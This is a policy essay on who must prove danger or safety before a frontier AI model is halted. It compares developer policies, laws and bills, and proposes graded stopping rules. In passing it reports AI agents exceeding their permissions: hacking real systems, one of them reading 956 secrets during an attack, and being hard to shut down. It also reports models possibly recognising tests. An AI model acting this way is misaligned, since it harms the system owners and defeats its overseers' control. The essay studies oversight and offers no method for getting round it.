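In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that their safeguards could be bypassed. It lifted the controls the same month, so the restriction was shorter than the 32 days between the first sighting of OpenAI's agents online and the alert of 27 June.

A bypass is a real weakness, but its danger depends on how easily others can repeat it and how much harmful help the model then gives beyond what they could get elsewhere. Testers can investigate both questions while the public has no access to the model, so a short restriction can be right. It becomes harder to justify with each day customers go without the models, especially if some of them use the models to find and repair security flaws.

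Lifting the controls does not show whether they were warranted, because the dates alone fit three possibilities. If the bypass was serious and Anthropic repaired it, the restriction caught a fault. If testing showed that the bypass was minor, the restriction was a needless pause, though perhaps a sound decision at the time. If nobody tested or changed anything in the meantime, the restriction achieved very little.

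Status quo bias and omission bias would both have favoured leaving the models alone, so neither explains the restriction, but incentives might. Commerce Department officials did not bear Anthropic's losses, but the public could have blamed them if someone had used the bypass in an attack. They may therefore have been too willing to stop the models, whereas a company's managers tend to be too reluctant. The quick reversal is some evidence against this explanation, because officials who cared only about avoiding blame would have had little reason to lift the controls, although pressure from Anthropic or its customers could have given them one.

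A restriction on released models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since most of it came from a model that OpenAI kept for internal research. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

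## Who must prove what under current AI rules and proposals

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its 2026 pauses. Other companies' policies and several laws and bills also deal with stopping AI models. They differ in who may stop a system, who must prove what, how strong the proof must be, and whether the system runs during a dispute.

### Developers' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection or to be held back. Under all three policies, the company carries the burden of proof but also judges whether it has met it.

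| Policy | Who may stop a system | Who must prove what | Standard | While the matter is unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic argues in a published report that the risk is low | Its own judgement, with some outside review | Models already in use can keep running |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Staff must show that safeguards are good enough | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Release waits, and at the highest danger level development waits too |
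| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The company's internal review bodies | Staff must make a safety case for the model | The remaining risk is acceptable | Release waits |

Anthropic used to promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, which it described as a voluntary framework. The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It relies heavily on periodic risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low.

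Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. Since April 2026, the trustees can also request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. But a review of a finished report can come too late to hold a model back. METR published its reviews of the August 2026 report in October and November, more than three months after the mid-July date of the models it assessed.

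OpenAI's framework has two main danger levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Early evidence that Astra might be Critical therefore gave OpenAI a reason to pause training, not just delay release. Google DeepMind's staff must write a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level" and, for some dangers, before using it widely within the company.

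Competition can weaken these promises. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A developer could therefore meet its own standard partly because a rival's weaker safeguards allowed it to lower that standard.

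### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Some rules apply as soon as a developer can no longer show that a danger is absent. For example, on 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established whether Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for previous models. OpenAI took a similar approach that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

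Anthropic had the burden of proof and did not meet it, but still released the model because failure triggered safeguards rather than a halt. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Most users lost very little, so a false alarm would have done little harm. The same rule would be much harder to accept if every doubt took a model offline.

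Such a rule also needs somebody to check that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised one of its past risk ratings.

Developers also write the thresholds that trigger these rules, and can change or misread them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for AI that automates AI research among the changes since the previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

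### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports this rating by arguing that models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

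Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

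What follows from this finding depends on the rule:

- If a regulator must show that catastrophic harm is likely or imminent, it fails, and the models keep running.
- If Anthropic must show that the risk is probably low, it succeeds, and the models keep running.
- If Anthropic must confidently rule out dangerous misalignment, it fails, and the models stop.

Someone could therefore cite METR's review to support either decision without misquoting it. People who report only that METR agreed with Anthropic assume that critics bear the burden of proof or that the standard is modest, while people who report only the word "inadequate" assume that Anthropic must meet a demanding standard.

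METR's reason for agreeing may also stop applying. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the next generation needs a new argument, and the old finding shouldn't carry over the way NASA's record of safe flights did.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is immature. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If no methods are settled, neither a regulator nor a developer can meet a demanding standard of proof now, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose most hard cases.

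Access to evidence matters too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR was judging the argument and did not find that the risk was high, but its judgement would be enough to stop a model under a rule that required Anthropic to prove its case.

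### Laws in force

Governments can already stop some models, but under very different laws. The table covers these laws and the main American proposals of 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who may stop a system | Who must prove what | Standard | While the matter is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department | The department decides, and the company must seek a licence | A national security or foreign policy reason | The restriction applies |
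| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The Commission must justify a measure | For ordering safety fixes, "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | A measure applies unless a court suspends it |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | The attorney general must prove a violation | More likely than not | The model keeps running |
| House "kill switch" bill (July) | Department of Homeland Security | The department must find an emergency | An emergency such as loss of control | A company that ignores an order risks daily fines |
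| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Federal government | The government must judge a model unsafe, and the company can sue | Under negotiation | The release probably stays blocked |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A court, at the government's request | The government must prove the danger | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available until the court rules |
| Amodei's proposal (November) | Federal government | The company must assess the risk, then the government must find it unacceptable | "Unacceptable risk" to the public | Depends on an administrative process |

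The Commerce Department used export controls for its June restriction on Anthropic. The department barred only foreign nationals from the two models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the judicial review that other agencies' decisions face, so a company is unlikely to make the department prove its case quickly.

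The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer then has to argue that it is an exception. The Commission can demand information about a model and test it. If testing raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where necessary and appropriate. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

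The Commission needs much less evidence to test a model than to act against it, so it should not get stuck as *Columbia*'s engineers did. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such testing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives nobody the power to halt a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, which gives legal force to otherwise voluntary policies but may also encourage developers to promise less in them.

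New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

### Bills in Congress

A House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make similar duties federal. Large developers would have to explain how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. But the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and absorb the frontier safety laws of California,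 New York and Illinois.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan, argues that the country needs one clear framework that protects people without holding back innovation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, replied that the draft would make federal standards the most that states can require, rather than the least. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

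Both men supported the "kill switch" bill, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require a way to shut down the most powerful models, and in certain emergencies the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it or otherwise limit the model. Steinhauser pointed out that no law now guarantees that a company can switch off its own system. OpenAI's trouble shutting down its models in 2026 supports his point.

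The bill leaves much of the standard to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would decide which companies, models and incidents it covers. If the agency defined an emergency narrowly, the government would have to wait for strong evidence, as the NRC's staff thought they had to at Davis-Besse. The bill's penalties also encourage companies to obey a shutdown order before contesting it. A company without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Those fines would deter most companies, but one that earned more than $20 million a day from a model could still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply.

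Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of certain models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they had published no text by 14 September.

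If the company sues, who carries the burden of proof depends on the standard the judge applies. The judge might ask only whether the agency had a reasonable basis for its decision, and the company would then have to show that the agency had been careless or arbitrary. Or the law might require the agency to convince the judge that the model is dangerous. The METR review could be enough for the agency under the first standard but would probably fall well short under the second.

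### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's proposal

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the government and sets a very demanding standard. A court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after June. But a danger that evaluators cannot rule out would not by itself meet the standard, and a fast-moving incident could be over before a judge had read the court filings.

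Safety advocates also objected that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed and would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state law it would displace.

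In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). At the end of November, about six weeks after the leak, he published an outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that goes much further than the leaked draft. It would let the government block releases, as well as training and use inside a company, if they posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would guard against secretive or arbitrary decisions.

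This outline splits the burden of proof between companies and the government. A company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model. The company would therefore have to produce much of the evidence, but the government would still have to conclude that the risk was unacceptable. The effect of this split depends largely on how "unacceptable" is defined and whether a model could run during a dispute.

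One part of the proposal would impose a delay without requiring proof of danger. A model with significantly greater abilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Evaluators would have that time to look for faults.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some smaller steps, including a trial of a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety by January. That condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, although Anthropic still decides whether they have met it.

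Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would slow AI development:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |

The estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty and assume that the waiting period applies throughout. Lifland says Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, while other research continues, and estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days. A waiting period can be useful even if it barely slows the field, because evaluators need only enough time to find a fault in the model they are testing.

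Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, given how poor risk assessment methods are. He still thinks this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and to pause that research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Like a waiting period, a limit on computing power avoids the burden of proof, since nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous.

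Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a demanding test for stopping because it puts the burden of proof on critics, who would have to convince the company that safety is impossible.

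Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two other parts of the proposal. States could mostly go further than federal law, and a company that complied with federal law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. Lawsuits put the burden of proof on the people harmed and usually begin after the harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think lawsuits are necessary but can't ensure safety alone.

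David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't, because risk assessments, licensed testers and embedded evaluators all cost money. But the waiting period would most restrict whichever company has the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic, and the government could halt Anthropic's internal training as well as its releases. The charge fits the October draft better, because that draft would have overridden some state laws while making it very hard for the government to stop a model.

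## Setting the burden of proof for halting frontier AI

The policies, laws and bills of 2026 differ on who must prove what before an AI system is halted. Some people think developers should have to show that their systems are safe, while others think anyone who wants a halt should have to show danger. The burden could also shift as evidence comes in and the halt gets longer. A shifting burden looks the most workable, but only if people write down the rules for shifting it before a warning arrives.

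### The developer must show safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their risks are below limits chosen by a regulator. The case for this goes roughly as follows:

1. A frontier system could kill many people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer knows the system best and controls most of the tests.
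3. Other dangerous industries already have to prove safety. US reactor designers, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.
4. A lack of evidence of danger is therefore not enough, and a developer that can't show the risk is low should not run the system.

Wasil and colleagues suggest, as examples, maximum probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for a loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had shown it was safe.

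The developer would normally present its evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a safety case covers a given use in a given environment, and that engineers keep it up to date until the system is retired. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

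There may be no way to supply enough of this evidence, in which case the rule amounts to a ban. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 tries takes about 300,000 independent tries without a failure, and each has to be a fair test of the real danger. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI lacks.

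Some developers have argued that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that this argument will no longer hold for the most capable systems, and cites the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that no known safety case shows a model to be harmless because it is aligned. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a case.

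Defenders of requiring proof of safety can reply that being unable to show a dangerous system is safe is a reason to worry, not a reason to run it. This is only partly convincing, because the same ignorance affects every estimate of the danger. A better reply is that developers can prove something narrower. For example, a company might be unable to show that public release is safe but still be able to show that a few staff can safely use the model offline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring proof of safety could encourage phased releases.

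### Whoever wants a stop must show danger

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies by default. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that innovation should be innocent until proven guilty:

1. Most new technologies do more good than harm.
2. People find many faults only by using a technology and learning from mistakes.
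3. Nobody sees the benefits that a ban prevents, so regulators underrate them.
4. Courts, recalls and consumer law can usually deal with harm afterwards.
5. Critics should therefore have to prove a risk, using an analysis that also counts what a restriction would cost.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, raises a different problem for people who want developers to bear the burden of proof. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against possible harm before they have proof of it. Under its weak version, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids every option, because inaction and regulation create risks too. Stopping a model that hospitals use to find security flaws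 could expose them to attack, so the strong version could also require proof that stopping is safe.

Sunstein's argument doesn't support Thierer's default, though, because it defeats any rule that considers the risks on only one side, including a rule that ignores the risk of carrying on. Sunstein also thinks the precautionary principle appeals to people partly because of loss aversion. Loss aversion favours restricting a new technology, but once customers depend on a model, it favours leaving the model on.

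Trial and error also works only if people can recover from the error. Thierer partly accepts this, and allows the strictest precautions for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He puts autonomous weapons in that category, so much of the dispute about frontier AI is over whether frontier AI belongs there too. Critics who must prove the danger may lack access to the evidence, as *Columbia*'s engineers did.

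In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (September 2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman criticized a bill that would pause AI development for an indeterminate period. They cited a projection that the AI industry would invest $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is a serious argument against halting a whole industry with no end date, but it has little bearing on stopping one model for a week.

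Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She also doubts that a halt would last for an extremely long time, and compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. She adds that she may be missing something. Most of Japan's reactors stayed off for years after Fukushima, which is one reason to take the worry about a long halt seriously. A pause can become the new status quo, so it needs an end date or a scheduled decision on whether to continue it.

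### A burden that moves

The case for shifting the burden of proof over time is that a short pause usually does much less harm per day than a long one, the evidence changes as people investigate, and the developer can usually supply evidence about its own system fastest. So the developer should carry the burden just after a serious warning. Once investigators have had time and access, the burden should shift to people who want the stop to continue.

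Amodei's June 2026 essay applied a similar idea to legislation. Axios reported that he thought the country might need rules more aggressive than mandatory testing if AI became more of a threat. Lawfare quotes him as saying that an honest search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

A burden of proof that shifts from one side to the other is easy to abuse or misunderstand. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the burden shifted without anyone announcing it. A developer also has a reason to stall if it knows the burden will pass to its critics after a week. The rule should therefore state in advance what shifts the burden, and the week should include only days on which investigators have full access.

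Investigators must also be able to finish useful work in a week. LawAI, a research institute, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI. If so, governments can't wait for an emergency to start hiring.

### The graded rule in numbers

A graded rule raises the stopping threshold as a pause becomes more expensive. Suppose a real fault does $500 million of harm a day. A pause costs $5 million a day in the first week, while most customers can wait, and $40 million a day after that. Dividing the daily cost of the pause by the daily harm gives a threshold of 1% in the first week and 8% afterward. The earlier alarm made a fault 3.9% likely. At that probability, the rule supports a pause during the first week but not after it.

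| | First week | After the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing for a day | $5 million | $40 million |
| Average cost of running for a day at 3.9% | $19 million | $19 million |
| Stopping threshold | 1% | 8% |
| Better choice at 3.9% | Pause | Run |

Pausing the system for the first week costs $35 million, while running it would cost about $135 million on average. The system should restart on the eighth day unless the investigation has raised the estimated chance of a fault above 8%. If the second test described earlier also indicates a fault, the estimated chance rises to 24% and running costs about $122 million a day, so the pause should continue. If that test is clean, the system can restart at once.

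A test that is nearly finished and needs the system switched off is an exception. Pausing for two more days would cost $41 million more than running. But there is about a one in eight chance that the test will indicate a fault, and staying off during a ten-day repair would then save about $820 million. The test is worth about $100 million on average, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the company should wait for it.

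Even after the burden of proof shifts to the people who want to keep the system off, they need to show only an 8% chance of a fault. If they had to show that a fault was more likely than not, the system would restart even with a 24% chance of a fault, when the expected loss from running it would be three times the loss from the pause.

If on the eighth day experts can say only that the chance is between 4% and 12%, the decision depends on the burden of proof. The system should restart if investigators had everything they asked for, but stay off if the developer withheld logs or delayed a test.

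The thresholds depend on how much harm a fault would do. If it did $5 billion of harm a day, they would be 0.1% and 0.8%, and the same warning would justify a long pause. The sudden jump in cost after seven days is a simplification, since in practice the cost of a pause would probably rise gradually.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often have to decide whether to stop a trial before they have all the data. Each time they check the data for a significant result, they risk another false positive. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that the false positive rate rose from the usual 5% to above 8% with two checks and to about 11% with four.

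The O'Brien-Fleming method keeps repeated looks at the data from raising the false-positive rate by requiring very strong evidence early on and less later. It measures evidence with a z-score, the difference between two groups divided by the standard error of that difference. A single test normally requires a z-score beyond 1.96. With several looks, researchers set the cutoff for each one by multiplying the final cutoff by the square root of the ratio of total planned data to data collected so far.

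*A randomized clinical trial of unfractioned heparin for treatment of sepsis* used a version of this method to decide whether to stop early if heparin was working. The *p*-values come from the trial, and the z-scores follow from them:

| Data collected | Cutoff for the z-score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.44 | 0.0006 |
| Two thirds | 2.43 | 0.0151 |
| All | 1.99 | 0.0471 |

After a third of the data, for instance, the cutoff is 1.985 × √3, or 3.44.

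The O'Brien-Fleming method makes stopping hardest at the start, when the graded rule makes it easiest. The difference makes sense because ending a trial is usually final and loses the rest of the data, while a pause is reversible. AI developers could still copy the method's practice of setting limits in advance and correcting for repeated looks at the data.

Trials don't rely only on statistical cutoffs. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, a study of premature babies, requires a z-score above 3.66 to stop for harm at the first look, but its monitoring board can also recommend stopping over unanticipated safety concerns. A rule for halting AI also needs to allow a halt for dangers that nobody listed. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that the usual 5% error rate is arbitrary and should in principle depend on the consequences of a mistake.

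Members of these boards are often independent of the trial. For a study of blood transfusions in Uganda, *A randomized control trial to compare mortality* describes a board with a hematologist, a methodologist and a biostatistician, none affiliated with the study. In the heparin trial, only the board and one statistician could see results by treatment group. A similar board for an AI developer should see the raw alerts, because a summary written by the company could leave out the most worrying ones.

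An independent monitoring committee doesn't always have the authority to stop a trial. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, the committee advises, but the trial's own steering group decides whether to stop. This arrangement would be a weaker safeguard at an AI company that stood to lose millions of dollars a day by pausing its system.

### Toyota's cord

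On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord, or in some plants press a button, to call a team leader for help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. It stops there unless the worker and the leader have solved the problem and the leader has canceled the call.

Most of the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the line to keep moving, and the worker doesn't have to prove there is a fault. A false alarm causes little disruption because the leader can often clear it before anything stops. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts works much the same way.

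The comparison does not hold when a system can do serious damage during the wait. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the hours between an alert and the first attempts to stop them. For a possible break-in, stopping the affected run immediately and letting a leader restart it would be safer. Who has the authority to order a halt can depend on its size. Any on-call engineer might be able to halt one run, while halting all training might require a senior manager.

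### Triggers and decision-makers

With an automatic trigger, people don't have to argue during an incident about whether to act. The best triggers are events that staff can easily confirm, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or a monitor failing.

Triggers based on a model's abilities are harder to design. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards as models pass successive levels of capability. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In a commentary with the same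 title as OpenAI's piece, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a safeguard requirement would be a real limit if outsiders enforced it, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce it.

Proposals also differ on whether outsiders can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which an evaluator could not block a release, with Anthropic's June framework, in which the government could block or reverse one. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) writes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, while in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression.

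One option is to have different people decide at different stages of a halt. Staff could stop a system at once, because they see the warning first. An independent board could decide whether the stop continues past a week, and a court could review the board's decision. Board members should have no financial interest in the outcome and should publish their reasons.

### Who pays, and who needs protection

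A developer that bears the full cost of needless pauses has a reason to resist pausing, and a regulator may order too many pauses if it bears none of that cost. An industry fund could share the cost. About 96 of every 100 warnings like the one in the example are false, and a one-week pause costs $35 million. If the fund covered half the cost of pausing for those false warnings, it would pay about $1.7 billion. Pausing for all 100 warnings would prevent about $13.5 billion in harm on average. The fund should not pay developers that ignored earlier warnings or skipped required monitoring.

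People who call a pause need protection even if they turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, cutting a manager's personal loss from a pause brought their private threshold down to the company's 1%. The company could promise not to penalize anyone who calls a pause and records what they saw and why it worried them. It should also record who decided to continue after a warning, so that the person who stops the system isn't the only one people remember.

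### Evidence for restarting

People should agree on restart conditions before they need them, since pressure to resume grows every day. The ordinary conditions could be:

- Investigators have explained the warning, or a test that would probably have found the fault has come back clean.
- Engineers have repaired any fault, and another search at least as strong as the one that found it finds nothing.
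- Somebody has checked that the monitors and the off switch work.
- A person who doesn't depend on the restart has approved it.

After the first week, the graded rule may require a restart before the developer has met all of these. In the example, the system restarts on day eight at 3.9% even if nobody has explained the alarm. A partial restart may then be better than a full one. If keeping the system's agents offline cuts the possible harm to a tenth and costs $10 million a day in lost business, the total averages about $12 million a day, compared with $19 million for full operation and $40 million for staying off.

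The evidence should also match the use being resumed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* describes a Google DeepMind safety case that covered internal use of a model but not customer use. Evidence that a model is safe for a small research team does not justify releasing it to the public.

### Developers who avoid looking

If every warning can lead to an expensive pause, a developer may prefer not to have warnings. In the example, the alarm goes off in about 10% of systems and leads to a $35 million pause, so using it costs the developer about $3.6 million on average. A developer that expects others to bear most of the harm from a missed fault could save money by switching the alarm off.

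The simplest remedy is to treat missing monitoring as a warning. A developer that can't show what its agents did last week would have to stop the unmonitored runs until it could. Fines could also help, but if auditors catch missing monitoring one time in five, the fine must be above $18 million to outweigh what the developer saves by not monitoring. Auditors also need to plant test faults, because a monitor can be running and still detect nothing.

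*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that developers might stray from their own safety cases because following one may be technically difficult, require costly monitoring or rule out lucrative uses. A safety case therefore needs inspections after approval as well as before it.

### False alarms that wear people out

About 25 of every 26 alarms in the example are false, so staff might start to ignore or disable them even if each pause is worthwhile.

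A quick second check during the pause would help. Of 1,035 alarms, 40 come from real faults. An independent test as accurate as the alarm would let the company end 90% of the needless pauses early, but it would also clear 8 of the 40 real faults. Over a week, the shorter pauses would save about $32 billion and the 8 missed faults would cost $28 billion, a small net gain of about $4 billion. The test would still do better than ignoring one alarm in five at random, which would miss as many faults and avoid only 20% of the needless pauses.

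The company should also track how often each alarm is false and fix the ones with the highest rates. Raising every threshold would be easier but would also delay the detection of real faults.

### Rivals that keep going

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and its technical lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depend on each other's cooperation and partly on regulation.

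Some of the company's loss isn't a loss to the public. If $3 million of the $5 million daily cost is business that moves to a rival, the public loses only $2 million, and its threshold is 0.4% instead of 1%. But a pause prevents less harm if the rival's model has the same fault. If 40% of the harm would still occur through the rival's model, the pause avoids only $300 million a day, and the public's threshold rises to about 0.7%.

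Shared triggers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. When one company's warning suggests a fault that other models may have, a regulator could require every developer to run the same check that week. This seems especially reasonable for containment failures, since models from several companies hacked real systems in 2026. Companies might also copy each other voluntarily. Amodei says rivals became more interested in Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates told them they had chosen Anthropic because of those practices. He has an obvious motive to believe this, and copying a popular practice is much easier than copying an expensive pause.

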